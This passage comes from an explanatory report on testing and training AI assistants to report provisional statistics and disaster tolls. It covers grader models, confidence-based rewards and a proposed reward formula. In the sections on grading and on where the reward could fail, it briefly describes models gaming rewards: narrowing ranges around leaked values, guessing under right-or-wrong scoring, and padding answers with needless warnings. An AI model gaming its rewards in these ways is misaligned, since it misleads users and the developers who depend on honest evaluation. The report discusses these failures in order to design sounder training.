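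Models released later may have learned the final values in training, so the test needs a steady supply of new events. Questions that nobody can answer yet are the safest. For example, a tester could already collect ranges for the March 2026 payroll benchmark, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics will finalise in February 2027.

### Letting a model do the grading

Researchers usually have a language model compare each answer with the answer key, because having people read thousands of answers is expensive. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) that such graders sometimes ignore the key when it contradicts what they learned in training.

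Researchers replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers of the same type and told the grader models to follow the key they were given. On FreshQA, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97 to 64 percent, and it often rejected answers that matched the new key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 98 to 95 percent. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 33 points to about 22, while asking it to reason step by step made the drop slightly larger.

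A grader with this weakness could reject the revised figure of 19,000 jobs for May 2025 because it had memorized the earlier 139,000. The danger may be smaller than GPT-4o's result suggests, since the effect was weaker for fast-changing facts, which models have probably memorized less firmly. Lee and colleagues also used arbitrary wrong answers, which are easier to reject than an earlier version of the same figure.

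Graders can also penalise the details that make an answer about a provisional figure useful. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean law, a model grader agreed with people 88 percent of the time, and most of the answers it unfairly rejected were more specific than a short answer key. A grader could likewise reject an answer that includes a date and a scope if the key is just "4,000".

Rules about numbers can cause similar problems. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reproduces a set of grading instructions that treats "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as no attempt at an answer when the key is 120k. Under that rule, "at least 164" could earn no credit once the toll passed 164, even if it was the right wording when the assistant answered.

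A list of replaced documents helps a grader only if the list is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested graders on answers that cited replaced documents when the list omitted some of the replacements. In a follow-up, the graders could reply that the list conflicted with the documents they were shown. Gemini did so in 14 of 24 such cases, and the other graders rarely or never did. An incomplete archive of vintages could mislead a grader in the same way.

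A safer arrangement, though untested for this purpose, is to have the language model only extract the value, date, scope and producer from each answer, without seeing the answer key. An ordinary program would then compare the value and date with the archive. Matching the scope would still take some judgment, since "new homes" and "newly built homes" may not mean the same thing. The testers could also plant answers with known faults, such as the right toll with yesterday's date, and publish how many the grader missed.

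### Figures that never become final

Foresight is hardest to grade when the producer never stops revising the figure. GDP is the best-studied case. The Bank of England publishes ranges for past as well as future growth because it expects the official figures for past quarters to change. Galvão and Mitchell (2023), in *Real‐Time Perceptions of Historical GDP Data Uncertainty*, in effect graded the Bank's foresight by comparing those ranges with later revisions. They found that past revisions were enough to measure the uncertainty accurately, without expert judgment.

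The result of such a comparison can depend on which version of the figure is used as the outcome. *The GDP fan charts*, an evaluation of the Bank's growth forecasts, used two estimates of GDP and reached somewhat different conclusions about the longer-term forecasts with each. The econometrician Francis Diebold adds on the blog fxdiebold (2020) that the published figure is only an estimate of true GDP, and wonders how the usual forecast tests would have to change to allow for that.

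Testers can choose two versions of the figure in advance, such as the payroll estimate after its first benchmark and the one five years later, and grade the answer against both. If an assistant's ranges do well against one and badly against the other, the testers should report both results.

Graders could check a death toll against the official count after 90 days and again after a year. In Venezuela, an assistant that expected many of the missing to be dead could be right about the deaths from the earthquake and still lose marks against the official toll. The question would therefore have to be explicitly about the official toll.

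Later versions don't settle every disagreement. *WikiContradict* (2024), a test built on contradictions within Wikipedia, gives full credit only to answers that present both conflicting claims without preferring one. A test that used this rule for Urda would have to apply it only to answers given before the accident investigator corrected its toll.

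## How training could reward good reporting of moving figures

A developer can use grades like these to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer first has to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document about how their models should behave, and both documents discuss uncertainty.

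### What the developers' own rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty, "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances". As a rule of thumb, it recommends mentioning uncertainty whenever the uncertainty would, or should, influence what the user does. For numbers the assistant is unsure about, it recommends round figures, words such as "about" and sometimes a range. By default, the assistant should not express its own uncertainty in percentages or confidence intervals.

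These rules address gaps in the assistant's knowledge. With a provisional figure, the assistant can know exactly what the producer published, even though nobody knows what the producer will publish next. Rounding the published number would only make it harder to trace to a release.

The 2025 document also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. An as-of statement does well because it can be confident and still be right after a revision.

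One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily such rules can go wrong with real statistics. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer gives about 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025, from the website Worldometer's reworking of United Nations data. The rejected answer gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, which OpenAI says is probably out of date. The numbers differ by 14 percent, far more than a country is likely to grow in about two years. Most of the gap probably exists because one producer counted people and another estimated them. A model that learned from this example to prefer the newest date would have given the wrong death toll for the Urda train crash on the evening of 29 October.

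OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes could apply when a user quotes last month's figure. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

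Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes its list of honesty properties, which includes "calibrated". Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies. This helps with a disputed death toll, but it doesn't settle how Claude should word a correctly copied number that its producer expects to revise.

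Neither company claims that its models always follow these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that Claude may fall short of its ideals, and OpenAI made a similar admission in 2025. A model's behavior depends partly on which answers earned rewards during training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a bare number

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

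Under this rule, a model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average from guessing and none from declining, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that declining is never the best choice if it always earns zero and at least one possible answer has some chance of being marked right.

A date or a range earns nothing extra under right-or-wrong grading, and it gives a strict grader more to object to.

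The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to charge for mistakes accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake costs 3 points.

Suppose an assistant remembers that the first count of July's new homes was 4,000, but thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that this is still the latest release. Under right-or-wrong grading, giving the bare number has an expected score of 0.6. Under the threshold rule, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the assistant does better to decline. If it searches and becomes 98 percent sure of the figure, answering does better still, with an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.92.

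The threshold rule works well for testing whether the assistant has the latest release, but badly if the answer key is a later revision. On 20 August, no single number has a 75 percent chance of matching the October total, so the rule would teach the assistant to say nothing about the July homes figure. The user would be better off with the count available in August and a range.

### Adding confidence to the reward

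Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the model's stated confidence into the reward itself. Their method, called RLCR, has the model reason about a question, answer it and then state a probability $q$ that the answer is right. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard scoring rule for probabilities. A model might be right 60 percent of the time on some kind of question. If it always states complete confidence, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it states 60 percent, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36, which is the highest average that any stated confidence can earn.

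A model that can honestly report low confidence in a weak answer still gains by finding a better one. If it states its true chance $p$ of being right, it gets an average reward of $p^2$, which rises as the answer becomes more likely to be right.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They had removed some of the needed passages, so the model sometimes lacked the information to answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards using calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

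| Training questions | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The HotpotQA model with ordinary rewards was right about 63 percent of the time but nearly always stated full confidence, which accounts for the gap of 0.37. RLCR changed accuracy by only about a percentage point. It also improved calibration on kinds of questions that weren't in the training, but by less. Damani and colleagues note that right-or-wrong rewards can make calibration worse on other subjects, so a developer can't assume that a model trained to report its confidence accurately on mathematics will also do so on death tolls.

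RLCR also needs an answer that is either right or wrong. Training on provisional figures needs separate questions about the published number and the later one. For the later number, a range is more useful than a probability.

### How well models state numeric ranges

Models are poor at estimating ranges without help. FermiEval, a set of estimation questions published in 2025, asked several language models for ranges that should contain the right answer 99 percent of the time. The ranges contained it about 65 percent of the time. When the researchers adjusted the ranges using the models' past errors, coverage rose to the intended 99 percent. Adding past revisions to a new jobs figure also uses past errors to set the range, and in both cases a short program does the calculation.

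In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a study completed in November, Jhang (2026) tested whether six model configurations would do better if they had to consider several possible values. One version of each question asked for a single number. Another asked for five estimates with weights that added up to 1, and a program then calculated the weighted average.

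In one experiment, Jhang described an everyday situation, told the model what had happened next and asked how likely that outcome was. Since the prompt stated the outcome, the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. An assistant that has just read a published death toll could have the same problem as gpt-oss-120b and treat the number as doubtful if a prompt makes it list alternatives.

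The results for anchoring also differed between models. Jhang showed the models an irrelevant number, either one and a half times or two thirds of the true answer, and measured anchoring with an index on which 1 means that the estimates moved fully in proportion to that number. Asking for five estimates lowered the index from 0.95 to 0.34 in the small model Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. An old figure in a user's question could shift a model's estimate in a similar way.

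A later experiment suggests that most of the harm comes from asking for weights. On problems where the right probability can be calculated, asking for them raised the average error by 2.75 points. Taking a weighted average of one set of candidates instead of a simple average changed the error by only 0.05 points.

The order of the estimates may matter too. In a small pilot, GPT-4o mini's average error was 10.9 points with one estimate, 19.3 with five in any order, and 7.3 when it gave its best estimate first and then listed five from low to high. There were only four problems in each condition, so the result justifies testing the order but not yet adopting it. Jhang measured the error of the central estimate, so these experiments don't show whether the lowest and highest of the five would make a good range.

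### A proposal for training on past releases

The proposed scheme below combines these ideas with the two grades from the previous section. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant this way.

The developer picks a past hour, such as noon on 20 August 2026, and gives the model only the pages and data that existed then. The model answers a user's question and, in a separate field the user would never see, gives a 90 percent range for a named later version of the figure. The range has its own field because many good answers don't need one, and rewarding visible ranges would teach the model to include one in every reply.

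The reward has three parts:

$$R = F + C - \frac{S}{k}$$

$F$ measures fidelity and adds 0.25 points each for the correct value, release time, scope and producer. $C$ scores caveats. A specific and correct warning about a provisional figure adds 0.25, a warning that a settled figure may change subtracts 0.5, and everything else scores zero. $S$ is the interval score, which penalizes a range for its width and for misses. The developer fixes the constant $k$ in advance for each kind of figure so that $S$ doesn't outweigh the other terms.

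A program can calculate $F$ and $C$ immediately. It can also calculate $S$ immediately for past events, because the archive already holds the later value. For new events, the developer has to store the range and score it after the revision.

In the same invented country, the first count of July's new homes was 4,000. The named later version is October's count of 4,150, and $k$ is 4,000. The model produces three answers.

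The bare answer is:

> Builders finished 4,000 new homes in July.

The dated answer is:

> The statistics office's first count, published on 14 August, was 4,000 newly built homes. Late reports will change it in September.

The hedged answer is:

> Early housing figures are often unreliable, so I can't give you a firm number.

| | Bare | Dated | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, $F$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
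| Caveat, $C$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hidden range | 3,990–4,010 | 3,900–4,400 | 2,000–6,000 |
| Interval score, $S$ | 2,820 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Charge for the range, $S/k$ | 0.71 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Total reward | −0.21 | 1.13 | −1.00 |

The bare answer gives the right value and scope but no date or producer, and its narrow range misses the October total by 140 homes. The hedged answer's range contains the total but is too wide to be useful, and its warning gets no credit because it would apply to any early figure.

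A common training method compares each answer's score with the average score for the same question, which here is about −0.03. Training would make the dated answer much more likely, the hedged answer much less likely and the bare answer slightly less likely. Right-or-wrong grading with an answer key of 4,000 would have given the bare and dated answers one point each, so training would not have favored either over the other.

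Two details of the formula are easy to get wrong. Capping the penalty for a bad range can keep one huge miss from disrupting training, but a model that is likely to miss badly anyway then loses nothing by making its range even narrower. If the developer multiplies fidelity by the range score so that an answer needs both, a model with a negative range score could reduce its loss by getting the date wrong.

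### Where the reward could fail

Without a charge for needless warnings, a model could learn to add one to every figure. If the charge is too high, it could learn to leave out warnings that users need. Suppose the model thinks a figure is provisional with probability $r$. A specific warning gains 0.25 if it is and loses 0.5 if it isn't, so the warning pays only when

$$0.25\,r > 0.5\,(1-r)$$

or when $r$ is above two thirds. A model that was 60 percent sure a vote count was still open would therefore keep quiet about it. With equal amounts for the gain and the loss, the limit would be one half. These amounts are policy choices, and a developer could reasonably set a lower limit for death tolls than for housing statistics.

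Human raters could undo the training. Developers commonly have people compare two answers and reward the model for the one they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. A rater who sees the housing answers in August can't know about October's revision, and the bare answer is shorter and easier to read. In the example, the dated answer is ahead by about 1.33 points, so the bare answer wins if raters' preferences add more than that to its score. To prevent this, the developer could show raters the office's later releases beside each answer, or have only the program score these questions. It would still be worth asking ordinary users whether they find the dated answers tedious, since a program can't judge that.

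Leaked final values do more damage in training than in a test. If the model already saw October's final value of 4,150 in its training text, it can give a range from 4,149 to 4,151 and receive almost no penalty. In a test this inflates the score, but in training it teaches the model to give very narrow ranges, and the model may then do the same for new figures, whose later values it can't know.

As in a test, new events are the best protection against leaked values, but there are few of them, and by the time their revisions arrive the developer may have moved on to another model. Simulated releases could fill part of the gap. A program can invent a country, generate late reports and errors, and produce thousands of revision histories that are in no model's training data. But the model would learn whatever pattern of revisions the programmer thought of. Comparing the width of the model's ranges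 for events before and after its training cutoff would help to detect leaks of real values.

Disasters raise a different problem, because there are few of them and their tolls are revised in very different ways. The toll in Venezuela rose about fortyfold, while New York's 2001 count fell by more than half. A model trained on a few such cases could wrongly learn that early tolls usually rise, or that they usually fall.

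A single large miss could also dominate training. If an answer gave a zero-width range at Venezuela's first-morning toll of 164, its interval score against the later toll of 6,509 would be 20 × 6,345, or 126,900. With the constant from the housing example, that answer would lose 32 points. Scoring ratios instead of differences would help, because the important question early on is whether a toll will double or grow tenfold. Where there are too few comparable events, it seems better to reward only fidelity and a correct statement of what is still missing.

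The hardest case is a producer that changes its figures, or refuses to change them, for political reasons. The reward treats the producer's later number as the outcome, so a model learns to predict what the producer will publish. Between 2007 and 2015, Argentina's statistics office reported inflation far below private economists' estimates. A model trained on that series would have been rewarded for narrow ranges around numbers that few economists believed. The official count of deaths from Puerto Rico's hurricane was still 64 after 90 days, so a reward based on that count would have penalized a range wide enough to include 2,975.

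The fidelity part still works in these cases, because "the government reported 64 deaths" was true. For the range, the developer could ask only about the official figure and train separately on cases where an independent count later disagreed with it. Somebody would have to decide which producers are unreliable, and an AI company's own list would attract accusations of bias. A rule based on published evidence would be easier to defend, and under it President Trump's accusation against the BLS would not be enough to exclude the agency.

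### Instructions and better tools

Training is expensive and slow to reverse, so it makes sense to find out first how much a developer can achieve without it. The cheapest option is a standing instruction in the system prompt, for example:

> For a figure that its producer may revise, give the value, release date and producer in one sentence. Add a caveat only if a revision could change the user's conclusion. Don't warn about settled figures.

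A developer can write such an instruction in an afternoon and withdraw it the same day. It should help most when the model has the right information but leaves it out, and it can't supply a release date that no page contains. Instructions to ignore later knowledge also proved unreliable, and asking models to classify disagreements between their sources helped only modestly. Jhang's results suggest testing any instruction on each model separately, because the same request made one model more accurate and another less accurate.

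A tool that returns dated values can do more. The reply for the July homes could look like this:

```
value          4000
scope          newly built homes
reference      2026-07
released       2026-08-14
producer       statistics office
status         provisional
next_release   2026-09-15
range_90       3900 to 4400
range_target   release of 2026-10-15
```

A program would calculate the range from past revisions, so the model wouldn't have to estimate it. The model would already have all four parts of the fidelity grade and would only have to choose which details the user needs and put them into a sentence. For jobs, growth and inflation, where agencies keep good archives, this would probably improve reporting more than training would. The agency's next release would also reach every user without any change to the model.

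Such tools can't cover a disaster whose toll exists only in speeches and news reports. An assistant must then work out whether two articles got their number from the same official, or whether a page with a new date contains an old number. Instructions can describe that work, but practice on many past cases seems more likely to improve it. A developer could add the instruction and the tool, run the test from the previous section, and train on the kinds of questions the assistant still gets wrong. To check that the training helped, the developer would need to exclude some events from it entirely, not just some of the questions about each event.
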